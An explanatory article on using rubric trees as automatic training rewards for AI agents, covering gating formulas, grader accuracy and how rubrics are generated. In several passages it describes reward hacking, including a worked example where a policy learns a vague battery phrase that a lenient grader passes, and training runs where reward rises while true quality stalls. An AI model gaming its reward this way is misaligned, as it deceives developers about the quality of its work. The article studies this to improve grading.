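# Rubric trees as training rewards for AI agents: how reliable automatic grading of open-ended tasks can be

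## Why open-ended agent tasks need a different kind of reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks without an answer key. A person, or more often another language model, breaks good work on a task into small requirements. An automatic grader checks the output against each requirement, and training aims to raise the combined score. Researchers have applied the method to chat models and to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task with tools such as a search engine, a spreadsheet program or a code interpreter. The method's weak point is the grading, because a model in training gets better at whatever raises the score, which may not be the work people wanted.

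Reinforcement learning is a loop. The model being trained, called the policy, is a language model that writes text one fragment at a time, and its parameters determine how probable each possible next fragment is. The policy makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, which includes any tool calls and the final output. Something outside the policy then turns the rollout into a number, the reward. Finally, the training software updates the parameters, shifting them slightly so that the choices in high-reward rollouts become more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less probable. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on automatically generated training environments, describes a simple version in which the policy writes several candidate solutions to one question, a checking program returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for any other, and the training software updates the parameters before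 moving to the next question.

The policy gets no examples of good answers to imitate in this loop. The reward is the only information about quality in each update, so training does nothing to preserve strengths that the reward doesn't measure. There are also too many answers for people to grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew 16 answers from the policy for each prompt, and its medical set held about 20,000 prompts, so one pass through the set produces about 320,000 answers to score.

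### Where a program can do the scoring

For some tasks, a short program can check whether the output is right. It can compare a final number with the known answer, run code against a test suite, or check a database to see whether the agent made the booking. A verifiable reward is a training score based on a check like these, with a definite outcome. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" as a named method. The method keeps the objective of earlier training on human feedback but replaces the learned scoring model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise.

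Such a check is dependable. It gives the same output the same score every time and takes very few resources to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that flattery has no effect on a program that runs tests. When the policy starts behaving oddly, an engineer can read the program to see what it rewards.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far when it presents the approach as free of gaming on the ground that a model cannot trick a compiler. A compiler may be hard to fool, but the tests around it are also code and can have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) experimented with realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, tool calls and code. The bugs let whole classes of wrong outputs through, and search or reward-driven optimization then found those classes and produced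 outputs with high reward and low correctness. The advantage of a program is that its bugs do not change, so engineers can look for them and fix them before training.

### Tasks without an answer key

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent writing a research report has to identify relevant sources, combine evidence across them, support its claims with citations and organize the findings. Two excellent reports on the same question may share hardly a sentence, so grading a report by comparing it with a reference text does not work. Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that older metrics based on such comparisons tend to correlate poorly with human preferences.

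Even a financial model, which consists of numbers, can't be judged only by whether its answers are right. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 101 spreadsheet tasks, each with questions that have right answers. One task, a daily company forecast over ten years, has 130 questions, and a workbook can get them all right and still serve its users badly. If the dates do not all follow from a single cell, an analyst whose deal slips by a month has to find every cell that depends on them. Deeply nested formulas may return the correct value but be too hard for an auditor to follow. Poeltl and colleagues note that during Barclays' purchase of Lehman Brothers assets in 2008, an unclear spreadsheet led the bank to buy 179 additional assets by accident.

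How a shopping task can be graded depends largely on how it is posed. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), the agent must finish by recommending exactly one product, so success can be defined as matching the target product or meeting every requirement on a list. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on real commercial requests, which have no unique set of right products. One request involves a gift deadline that has already passed, a limit of one bag, and a hospital list that nobody has seen yet. Several purchases would be acceptable, and a good reply must also leave open whatever the shopper has not confirmed. *What Broke & Why* gives the rule of thumb that tasks should be made verifiable wherever possible. This is sound advice, but an agent trained only on a task narrowed in this way earns no reward for handling the parts that were removed.

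### A rubric in place of the missing check

Take a small invented task: find three laptops under $1,000 on which a film student could edit high-resolution video, and recommend one. No program can compare the reply with the right reply. But one can list what a good reply would have to do:

1. The reply names exactly three laptops.
2. The page it links for each laptop shows a price below $1,000.
3. The linked pages support every specification in the reply.
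4. The recommendation rests on something that matters for video editing, such as memory or the graphics chip.
5. The reply points out that the choice also depends on the student's editing software, which the request leaves unstated.

This list is a rubric, and each entry is a criterion. The grader, which decides whether each criterion is met, can be a program, a language model, or an agent that opens files and runs code. If the criteria have equal weights, a reply that meets four of the five earns a reward of 0.8. Longer rubrics can be arranged as a tree, in which higher entries combine the results of the checks below them. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the exact-answer reward is a rubric with a single criterion and a program as the grader.

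A program can check two of the five criteria. It can count the laptops, and it can fetch a page and compare the price if the page has a predictable layout. The other three need a grader that can understand text. In a professional rubric, the share of such criteria can be much larger. In MBABench-2.0, fixed rules check 20 of the 129 criteria, and an agent running on a language model checks the other 109. Some of those 109 require taste, such as whether row labels are clear. Others are easy for a person to check but hard to write a rule for. For example, a unit label may be one, two or three cells away from its number, and all of these layouts are acceptable.

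Papers call both kinds of check "verifiable", but in different senses. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* describes the strict sense, in which the mechanism that produces the reward must be deterministic, reproducible and tied to a criterion that someone outside can check. Criteria 1 and 2 can meet that standard, but criteria 3 to 5 are verifiable only in the sense that careful readers given the same reply and pages would usually reach the same verdict.

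That weaker property comes in degrees and can be measured. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) had investment bankers and an automatic grader mark the same spreadsheets, slides and memos against the same rubrics. The grader agreed with the bankers on 88.2% of verdicts, and the bankers agreed with one another on 84.6%. So the grader did about as well as a person could, given that the bankers themselves disagreed on about 15% of verdicts. Better wording can reduce that disagreement. For example, finance firms differ on whether costs should appear as negative numbers, so Poeltl and colleagues gave every agent a written house style, and their grader only had to check whether the work followed it. Some systems use both kinds of check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) pairs a rubric with small programs that test the hard constraints in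 a request.

### Where the idea came from

Rubrics now provide rewards that used to come from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the first release of ChatGPT, developers start from a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the first model, called the policy, using the reward model's scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls these scores at best a proxy for the real objective and warns that policies over-optimize them. Gunjal and colleagues add that reward models rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. A preference label also records only which answer a reader liked better, not whether the reason was accuracy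 or tone.

Written principles avoided some of these problems. Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, and the later Deliberative Alignment gave a language model an explicit list of rules, mostly about safety, and had it use them to produce or judge training data. When the rules changed, developers could edit the list instead of collecting new preferences. But a list that applies to every conversation has to be general, so it can require accuracy but not the mention of a particular drug interaction. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, evaluates replies using criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, and in 2025 Gunjal and colleagues, among others, turned such task-specific rubrics into training rewards. In their experiments, criteria specific to each prompt worked better than a fixed list of generic ones. *EvoRS* (2026) also describes a shift from broad principles to task-specific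 rubrics, though Wolfe doubts that the shift can be credited to any single paper, since instructions to language-model graders grew more detailed over time.

### What "without human annotation" covers

If every task needs its own rubric, people or models have to write thousands of them. "Without human annotation" means that no person writes the criteria for the training tasks or labels the policy's outputs as good or bad. BankerToolBench, in contrast, relied on human experts. Its rubrics average 150 criteria per task, and bankers spent hundreds of hours on them, adapting draft criteria supplied by language models. In total, 172 bankers put more than 5,700 hours into the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues produced about 9,000 research tasks with rubrics without manual expert annotation. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions and criteria from a collection of documents, GPT-5.1 checked them, and a smaller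 model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, graded the policy's reports during training.

People still influence the system indirectly. The documents came from Wikipedia and from OpenScholar, a store of scientific literature. Gunjal and colleagues had language models derive criteria from reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* uses no reference answers and builds everything from the prompt, so anything the rubric adds to the prompt has to come from the model that writes it. That model learned from human text and, if its developers trained it in the usual way, from human preferences too.

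Checking whether the grader is any good also takes human labels. Lau and colleagues needed bankers for this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used three strong language models as referees and justified the choice by comparing them with human graders in medicine and science. A training set can be built without human labels, but it is much harder to show that the training worked without them.

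### Three senses of reliability

Any reward for open-ended work, including a rubric score, is a proxy for the quality of that work. Reward hacking occurs when training raises this proxy reward but quality stays the same or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026), following a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, uses the term only when the true objective gets worse. Because the proxy reward can rise without quality improving, calling a grader reliable can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

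Reliability can mean accuracy on single criteria, which is how often the grader correctly marks a criterion as met or unmet. The BankerToolBench figure of 88.2% measures this kind of accuracy.

Reliability can mean ranking outputs correctly. Gunjal and colleagues tested this with pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one deliberately altered, and counted how often the approved answer scored higher. Graders of every size tested did better when shown a rubric, and the small ones improved most. A grader can make many errors and still rank outputs correctly, for example if it wrongly credits every output with the same two criteria. But when two outputs differ by only one criterion, a few errors can reverse their order. Training methods that reinforce the better rollouts in a group depend more on this ranking than on the absolute scores.

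Reliable grading can also mean that a higher score still indicates better work after the policy has been trained for thousands of rollouts to raise it. A grader that does well on single criteria can still fail at this. Suppose the laptop rubric has a sixth criterion, that the reply states each laptop's tested battery life in hours. Before training, out of 100 replies, 40 give the figures, 55 say nothing about batteries, and 5 say only that the laptops "last all day". The grader wrongly accepts those 5 and gets everything else right, so its accuracy is 95%. But looking up test results takes several steps and sometimes fails, whereas the phrase always passes. Suppose that after training 90 replies contain only the phrase and 10 contain figures. The same grader now passes all 100 and is right about 10. The reward for this criterion has risen from 45% to 100%, while the share of replies that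 deserve it has fallen from 40% to 10%.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed the same kind of divergence in real training runs. On medical answers the policy gave before training, the inexpensive grader GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three referees on 82.9% of criteria. When the policy trained against that grader, its reward rose sharply, while its score from the referees improved much less and then levelled off. With a stronger grader, which had agreed with the referees on 92.1% of criteria, the two scores stayed close together. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes this kind of comparison every 20 training steps, scoring the policy's answers with both the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family. Constant leniency in either grader would shift its scores but not widen the gap over time, so a widening gap is the sign of reward hacking.

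Even if the grader judges every criterion correctly, the reward can be flawed, because the rubric may omit something important. In the clinical-consultation experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised coverage of required content by five points, but the appropriateness of the answers fell by twenty-eight points. The paper measured appropriateness using criteria outside the training reward.

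## How a rubric tree turns many checks into one score

After the grader has marked every criterion, a formula turns the verdicts into a single number. The laptop rubric used the simplest formula, a flat average, which is the share of criteria that the output meets. A flat average counts each criterion whether or not the others are met, which is often wrong. For example, free breakfast at a hotel is worth nothing to a traveller who can't afford the room. In a rubric tree, the rubric's writers can make some criteria count only if others are met. The tree's structure also determines how much one wrong verdict changes the score, so a grader that is reliable enough for one tree may be too unreliable for another.

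### Gates and averages

*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, June 2025) is a benchmark of 130 tasks in which an agent searches live websites and returns an answer with links to its sources. Many of the tasks have no fixed answer because prices and stock change daily, so each task has a rubric tree instead.

Each leaf of the tree is a single check that returns 0 or 1. Some leaves test a simple fact or a piece of logic, and others test whether a cited webpage supports a statement in the answer. Every node above the leaves computes its score from its children, the nodes directly below it. The score of the root, the topmost node, is the task's score.

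Rubric writers mark each child node as critical or non-critical. A critical node represents an essential requirement, and if it fails, its parent scores zero. Non-critical nodes allow partial credit. For example, one task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. Keeping to the budget is critical and each piece is non-critical, so an answer with four suitable pieces can still earn 4/5.

Gou and colleagues call the rule "gate-then-average". For a node $v$, let $K(v)$ be its critical children and $N(v)$ its non-critical children. Its score $s(v)$ is

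$$
s(v)=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if some } u\in K(v) \text{ has } s(u)<1,\\[4pt]
\dfrac{1}{|N(v)|}\displaystyle\sum_{u\in N(v)} s(u) & \text{if every } u\in K(v) \text{ has } s(u)=1 \text{ and } N(v)\neq\emptyset,\\[4pt]
1 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The last line covers a node whose children are all critical and all pass. A node with only critical children scores either 1 or 0. When a node has both critical and non-critical children, only the non-critical ones are averaged, so keeping to the budget adds no points by itself but is required for the furniture to count. A critical child must score exactly 1, so if it is a branch that scores 0.9, the parent gets zero.

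Some requirements make sense only in a certain order. If a task asks for a paper and then for the email address of its first author, checking the address is pointless once the agent has found the wrong paper. Rubric writers mark the parent of such steps as sequential, so the first failure stops all later checks. Earlier steps can keep their credit, so with two non-critical steps, the right paper and a wrong address would score 1/2.

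The trees have 34 leaves and 50 nodes on average, and the largest has 603 nodes. Each tree is part of a Python script written for one task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the scripts and repaired its own errors over several rounds. People then corrected them in two stages, first by reading them and then by running them on real answers from several agents. The tasks and scripts together took over 1,000 hours of human work.

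### Three hotels, ten checks

In an invented task, an agent must find three hotels in Lisbon, each under €150 a night, with breakfast included, and within a kilometre of a conference venue. The rubric tree for this task has ten leaves. One is a critical leaf directly under the root, which acts as a gate by checking that the reply names exactly three different hotels in Lisbon. The root also has three non-critical nodes, one per hotel, each with three critical leaves for price, breakfast and distance.

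Suppose the second hotel costs €170 and every other check passes. Its price leaf fails, so that hotel's node scores 0. The gate passes, and the root scores (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. A flat average of the ten leaves would give 0.9.

| Verdicts | Flat average | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks pass | 1.0 | 1 |
| One price check fails | 0.9 | 2/3 |
| All three price checks fail | 0.7 | 0 |
| One price check fails, and the grader wrongly fails the gate | 0.8 | 0 |

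The traveller can use two of the three hotels, so 2/3 describes the result better. The difference matters more when all three hotels are too expensive. The traveller can't use any of them, but the flat average is still 0.7, so an agent trained on it could collect most of the reward without ever solving the hard part of the search. The design rule in *Mind2Web 2* is to give partial credit only where a partial result is useful to the person who asked. The check on a source link also has to be critical wherever a statement can reasonably be expected to have one, so a correct price without a supporting page earns nothing.

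The last row of the table shows the drawback of this strictness. Suppose the grader mistakes a hotel's annex for a fourth hotel and marks the gate as failed. This error lowers the flat average by 0.1, but it lowers the tree's score from 2/3 to 0, the same score as a reply with no hotels. A gate can also hide differences in quality. A hotel that exceeds the price limit by €5 and a hotel that fails all three checks both score 0, so an agent gets no credit for improving from the second to the first.

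### What the 99% counts

Gou and colleagues report that their graders are right 99% of the time when judging a single leaf of the rubric tree. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of an answer's overall score.

Gou and colleagues sampled 15 tasks and took two answers to each, from different agents, leaving out answers that failed completely. An evaluator who knew the tasks but had not worked on the graders marked 720 leaves by hand. The automatic verdicts, from scripts using the language model o4-mini, differed from the evaluator's on 35 leaves. The evaluator and a developer of the graders reviewed those 35 together and attributed 27 to human error. In three of the other eight, the model got the leaf wrong. In four, the script couldn't reach the relevant text because it was in a collapsed section of a webpage. In the last, two sources gave different years, and Gou and colleagues did not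 count it as an error. That leaves 7 errors in 720, or 99.03% correct.

The review covered only the disagreements, so any mistake that the person and the grader both made still counts as correct. Before the review, the two agreed on 685 of 720 leaves (95.1%). The review seems sensible, since people tire when they check long answers against many webpages, but it accounts for the entire increase from 95% to 99%.

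Even if the 99% figure is accurate, more than 1% of answers may have received a wrong score. The 720 leaves came from 30 answers, about 24 each, so the seven errors may have affected as many as seven answers, nearly a quarter of the sample. Checking leaf verdicts also doesn't test whether the gates are in the right places. The evaluator approved all 15 trees but suggested changes to how strictly two of them give partial credit, such as removing it from one node.

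### How leaf errors combine

If a grader is right on each leaf with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ leaves of a tree right with probability $p^n$. The table applies this to 34 leaves, the average in *Mind2Web 2*. Its last column gives the typical random error (the standard deviation) in a flat average of the same leaves, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/34}$.

| Accuracy per leaf | Chance of no error in 34 leaves | Typical random error of a flat average |
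|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Suppose all 34 leaves must pass, and the agent has done everything right. Any grading error then fails a correct leaf and changes the score from 1 to 0. If the grader is right 95% of the time on each leaf, perfect work scores 1 about once in six attempts. The grader would have to be right on 99.7% of leaves for perfect work to score 1 nine times out of ten.

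If grading errors are independent, an all-or-nothing tree almost never rewards flawed work, though it very often fails to reward good work. An answer that misses one criterion passes only if the grader wrongly passes that leaf and makes no mistake on the other 33. At 95% accuracy, the chance of this is under 1%.

Averaging has a different weakness, which is that grading errors can make small improvements harder to detect. Some errors raise the score and others lower it, so they partly cancel. If the grader errs at the same rate $\varepsilon$ on met and unmet leaves, an output that truly meets a share $q$ of them has an expected score of $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)q$. At 95% accuracy, an output that meets 80% of its criteria scores 0.77 on average, give or take 0.04. That is close enough to separate good work from poor work, but when one output meets exactly one criterion more than another,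 the same grader ranks the worse one higher about one time in five and ties them about as often.

Most trees mix gates with averages, and their errors fall between those of all-gate and all-average trees. In the hotel task, if the grader judges each of the ten leaves correctly 95% of the time, a perfect reply gets full marks 60% of the time and scores 0.81 on average. With a flat average of the leaves, its average score would be 0.95.

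Real errors are not independent, though. The collapsed sections caused four of the seven errors in *Mind2Web 2*. If one misread page produces several wrong verdicts on the same answer, the errors are concentrated in fewer answers, so the chance of an error-free tree is higher than $p^n$. But errors with a common cause tend to shift scores in the same direction, so averaging cancels less of them. The accuracy of a single verdict also varies widely between graders and kinds of criteria, and many graders fall well short of 99%.

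### A tree that only averages

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without access to the original code. Its rubric trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Rubric writers worked with one of each paper's authors and kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. Writing each tree took several weeks.

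In a tree with no critical nodes, each node has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its siblings, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. Such a tree is equivalent to a weighted list of its leaves. If a leaf has half the weight under its parent, and the parent has a quarter of the weight under the root, the leaf counts for one eighth of the final score, the same as if it were listed directly with that weight. The hierarchy helps people break a large job into parts and set sensible weights, but it cannot represent that one result is worthless without another.

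That suits a benchmark meant to measure partial progress. Some leaves check whether the agent has written the right code, others whether the code ran, and others whether the results match the paper, so an agent can earn credit for code it never managed to run. But Starace and colleagues have one rule that works like a gate, which is that a submission without a script to rerun the experiments scores zero on every leaf about execution or results.

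Credit for code may not reliably predict credit for the rest of the rubric. In a cheaper version of the benchmark, Starace and colleagues graded only the leaves about code. The scores of an agent using OpenAI's o1 model on this version had a correlation of just 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark. The researchers recommend the cheaper version only as a noisy first indication.

*PaperBench* tested its grader against human marks on each leaf, using attempts to reproduce five papers. With the model o3-mini, the grader was right on 83% of leaves and cost about $66 per submission. With the larger o1, it was right on 84% and cost $830. If 34 leaves all had to pass, a grader with 83% accuracy would grade them all correctly about twice in a thousand attempts. The average *PaperBench* tree has over 400 leaves and no gates, so the random error in the overall score falls to about two points out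 of 100 if the leaves have similar weights.

Adding more leaves does not reduce systematic error. Suppose the 17% error rate applied equally to met and unmet leaves. A submission that met 20% of its leaves would then score about 30%, because the grader would have far more unmet leaves to wrongly pass than met leaves to wrongly fail.

### Trees written by a language model

*CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark of 420 tasks on 108 websites for agents that operate a web browser. A language model writes its rubric trees, which avoids weeks of expert work per tree. The benchmark uses the gate-then-average formula unchanged.

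When a task is created, the pipeline records which difficult operations it requires, such as setting a price slider or reading a chart. From the task description and this list, the model writes a Python script that builds the tree, with at least one leaf for each operation. The model also decides which nodes are critical. To limit mistakes, Xu and colleagues restrict it to a fixed set of functions, give it a hand-checked script to imitate, and have it debug and review its own code. (Other systems build trees from retrieved documents instead.)

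The software requires every child of a critical node to be critical too, so marking a node near the top as critical makes everything below it all-or-nothing. The instructions to the model therefore recommend keeping the main steps of a task non-critical. For example, one task has the agent collect material about artificial intelligence from five websites in turn, from film ratings to video analyses. If the paper search in the fourth step fails one of its critical checks, that step scores zero, but the other steps can still earn credit.

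Annotators examined 50 of the trees and judged 48 faithful to their tasks. Of the other two, one was too lenient about missing information and one did not fully cover a repeated requirement. This is encouraging, but the annotators judged each tree as a whole and did not test every gate separately.

Xu and colleagues tested verdicts on whole answers, whereas *Mind2Web 2* counted verdicts on single leaves. A person and the automatic grader each marked 100 answers as pass or fail, and they agreed on 96. But the person rejected 87, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed on 87. The grader passed 17 answers, and the person rejected four of those. If each pass earned a reward, almost a quarter of the rewards in this sample would go to answers the person had rejected.

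The grader passed all 13 answers that the person had passed. If its errors were independent, a strict tree should have failed some of these good answers. A *CAP* task involves about 11 difficult operations on average. If a pass requires correct verdicts on at least that many leaves, a grader with 95% accuracy would fail over 40% of perfect answers and would be very unlikely to pass all 13. So this grader probably errs mostly by accepting what it should reject. Thirteen answers is a small sample, but leniency is the kind of error that training exploited in the laptop battery example.

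*CAP* also shows how much the choice of formula can change a comparison between agents. The browser agent Comet had an average root score of 48%, about twice Manus's 23%. But Comet got a perfect score on 6% of tasks and Manus on 8%, a difference within the noise. Changing the grader had less effect. When Xu and colleagues rescored three systems with five language models, Comet's average ranged from 39% to 48%, but the order of the three systems stayed the same. However, these are averages over 50 tasks. Training compares several attempts at one task, where errors have much less chance to average out.

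### When every attempt scores zero

Even with a perfect grader, strict scoring can hold back training, because when every attempt in a group scores zero, there is no better attempt to reinforce. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on long tasks with an all-or-nothing outcome. Early in training, 96.5% of the model's attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no successful attempt.

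Using human annotation and a strong language model, Zhang and colleagues found that 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts still carried useful information, such as a valid operation or visible progress. The outcomes came from simulated environments, not rubrics, but a tree in which every node is critical would also give failed attempts no training signal. Non-critical nodes high in the tree can restore some of that signal if the model can already complete at least one branch.

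### Softer gates

The alternative to a hard gate is to reduce credit, but not remove it entirely, when a prerequisite looks doubtful. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called GEAR. The method addresses a failure of flat averaging, in which a criterion earns credit even though the condition that gives it value is missing. For example, a reply may earn points for using evidence when its facts are wrong. Flat averaging can also penalize a reply for leaving out a medical caveat when the reply gives no medical advice.

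GEAR links criteria directly. A language model reads the rubric once, before training, and draws links from prerequisites to the criteria that depend on them. Each link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 where a criterion applies only under a certain condition. The grader gives each criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion holds. The adjusted value is

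$$
\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \bigl(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr),
$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$. A criterion without prerequisites keeps its original score. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted values, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Suppose the grader gives 0.9 to "uses evidence" and 0.1 to its strong prerequisite, "the facts are correct". The multiplier is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the credit for evidence falls from 0.9 to about 0.25. Under a hard gate, it would fall to 0. The softer penalty also limits the damage from a grader's mistake. If the grader wrongly gives 0.2 to a strong prerequisite that was satisfied, the criterion that depends on it keeps 36% of its credit.

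Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each formula, using the same rubrics, grader and training budget, and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average final score was 66.4 with a flat average, 64.0 with hard gates, and 72.6 with GEAR. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. The final scores came from a larger model in the same family as the training grader, so it might have favoured the same kinds of answers as that grader. But GEAR also beat flat averaging by 5.4 to 6.3 points under each benchmark's own grading protocol, and in a blind comparison human annotators preferred its answers in 73% of the pairs where they had a preference.

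Hard gates did worse than no gates on both models. This is the most direct evidence about gating as a training reward, since *Mind2Web 2*, *PaperBench* and *CAP* all used their trees to test agents, not to train them. Gou and colleagues keep the scripts for 120 of their 130 tasks private, partly so that nobody uses them as a reward. However, the hard gates were tested under poor conditions. The training grader was a model with only 8 billion parameters, and a language model had drawn the links. When people audited 180 of these links, they accepted 91.7%, so roughly one gate in twelve should not have been there. The result might be different with a more accurate grader and hand-checked gates. The tasks also called for single written answers, without the long chains of dependent steps found in agent work.

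Clearer criteria alone gave more than half of GEAR's improvement, without its formula. Lv and colleagues wrote each prerequisite into the wording of the criterion that depends on it and then took a flat average. Over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. GEAR also can't represent alternatives, where meeting either of two criteria is enough. If the model that draws the links overlooks a prerequisite, the false credit stays in the reward.

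## How rubrics are written without human annotators

No formula can make up for a requirement that is missing from the rubric. When a language model writes the rubric, the simplest method is to show it the task and ask what a good answer should contain. The model then has to infer what matters. For the laptop request, it would easily include the price limit and the number of laptops, which the request states. It might omit the editing software, and it can't account for a popular laptop overheating when exporting video unless it looks that up.

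Criteria written from the request alone tend to be generic, invented, or unrelated to what real answers look like, a problem that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call "rubric drift" in *RubricHub*. An experiment in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* suggests that the problem is worst on factual questions. The model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to pick out the better answers in the RewardBench v2 benchmark. On factual questions, it scored 76.8 when it gave each answer a mark out of ten, and 69.4 when it checked each answer against a rubric that GPT-5 had written from the prompt. A rubric without the relevant facts probably drew the grader's attention to other things.

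### Writing the criteria before the task

Zhu and colleagues avoid much of the guessing by reversing the order. Their method, DeepRubric (June 2026), first gathers facts on which a research report could be checked and then writes a question that calls for them. It works as follows:

1. The software samples a seed topic from Wikipedia or a store of scientific papers, turns it into a broad question and retrieves documents about it.
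2. A language model reads the documents and proposes narrower questions, up to six at the top level and fewer further down. At least one has to concern alternatives, one risks or failures, and one quantities.
3. The software retrieves documents for each narrower question, and the model selects those that help to answer it. Questions without support in the documents go no further.
4. These steps repeat down to three levels below the topic. The result is an "evidence tree" with about 54 questions on average, 39 of them leaves.
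5. The model picks about five leaves that cover different aspects of the topic, merges their questions step by step into one research question, and writes about seven criteria.
6. A second model, GPT-5.1, checks the question and the rubric together.

Suppose the seed topic is desalination. One branch might lead to the energy use of reverse osmosis, which the documents give as 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. The finished question could ask how the main methods compare in cost and environmental effects, and one criterion could require that figure. Factual criteria like this one make up 58% of the total, and the grader sees each one with its supporting evidence. The rest are logical criteria, which cover comparison and reasoning, such as whether the report weighs energy use against brine disposal.

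The evidence tree only helps to write the criteria and, unlike the trees in *Mind2Web 2*, is not used for scoring. The score is a flat weighted average with no gates.

In the last step, GPT-5.1 can keep an example, revise it or drop it. It checks that the documents support the criteria, that the question and the rubric have the same scope, and that each criterion tests one thing without repeating another. Of 9,838 examples, it dropped 7.9%, revised 91.5% and left 0.6% unchanged, and the remaining 9,064 became the training data. Its instructions restrict it to evidence from the selected leaves, so it can correct the wording and scope but should not add facts of its own.

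Because DeepRubric works in the reverse order, it can't write a rubric for an existing question, and the questions it generates reflect what is in the documents more than what people want to know.

### What DeepRubric's criteria added to training

The rubric supplies half of the reward:

$$
R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}
$$

For $R_{\text{rubric}}$, the grader scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the software divides each score by 4 and takes the weighted average. $R_{\text{format}}$ checks for a properly marked answer, citations, a tool call and written reasoning. $R_{\text{search}}$ rises with the number of tool calls and reaches its maximum at six. $R_{\text{cite}}$ depends mostly on whether the cited sources support the claims, and partly on the number and placement of citations. An agent that makes six searches and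 formats its report correctly earns 0.3 however poor the content is.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it on three research benchmarks. With search tools but no training, it averaged 40.6. Training it to imitate 200 examples written by GPT-5.1 raised the average by 20.2 points to 60.8, and reinforcement learning with the rubrics then raised it by another 7.5 points to 68.3.

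DR Tulu-8B, a similar open agent whose rubrics change during training, reached 68.2 but took about 9,700 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 750 for DeepRubric. Part of that difference came from different hardware and a fast local document store. But DeepRubric also needed about a seventh as many rollouts, which neither the hardware nor the document store explains. When three evaluators compared 30 pairs of reports, they preferred DeepRubric's report in 12, DR Tulu's in 8, and neither in 10.

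To find out how much the evidence tree mattered, Zhu and colleagues kept the training questions the same and changed only the rubrics. They trained each version for 75 steps, about half the full run.

| How the criteria were written | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| From the evidence tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| From the evidence tree, not revised | 65.6 |
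| From the question alone | 64.8 |
| From the question and passages retrieved with it | 63.3 |

Rubrics written from the question alone raised the score from 60.8 to 64.8, almost two-thirds of the gain from the full method, although the other half of the reward also contributed. The unrevised tree added only 0.8 points, and revision added another 1.5. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the tree supplies most of the benefit, but these results support a weaker claim. The benchmarks had 100, 200 and 50 questions, so differences of about a point may be noise.

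The tree had a clearer advantage in a more direct test. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and made a copy of each with three to five facts changed, such as a date or a name. The grader scored the original above the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs with rubrics from the tree, and in 86.8% with rubrics from the question and retrieved passages, counting ties as half. The advantage in training was smaller, perhaps because a policy's attempts also differ in ways other than factual errors of this kind.

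### Research on a question that already exists

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) start from existing questions and have an agent research each one before it writes any criteria. The agent searches in several rounds, using what it has found to choose the next search. To learn how to judge an answer, it looks for established facts, the parts an answer needs, and common mistakes. It then turns its notes into single requirements, some of them about what the answer should not claim. The reward is the share of requirements the answer meets.

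Retrieved passages made the rubrics worse in the DeepRubric experiment. But the software there searched only with the original question, whereas this agent follows up on what it finds. The main experiments don't show whether following up makes research helpful, because they compare rubrics by different writers, not rubrics written with and without research.

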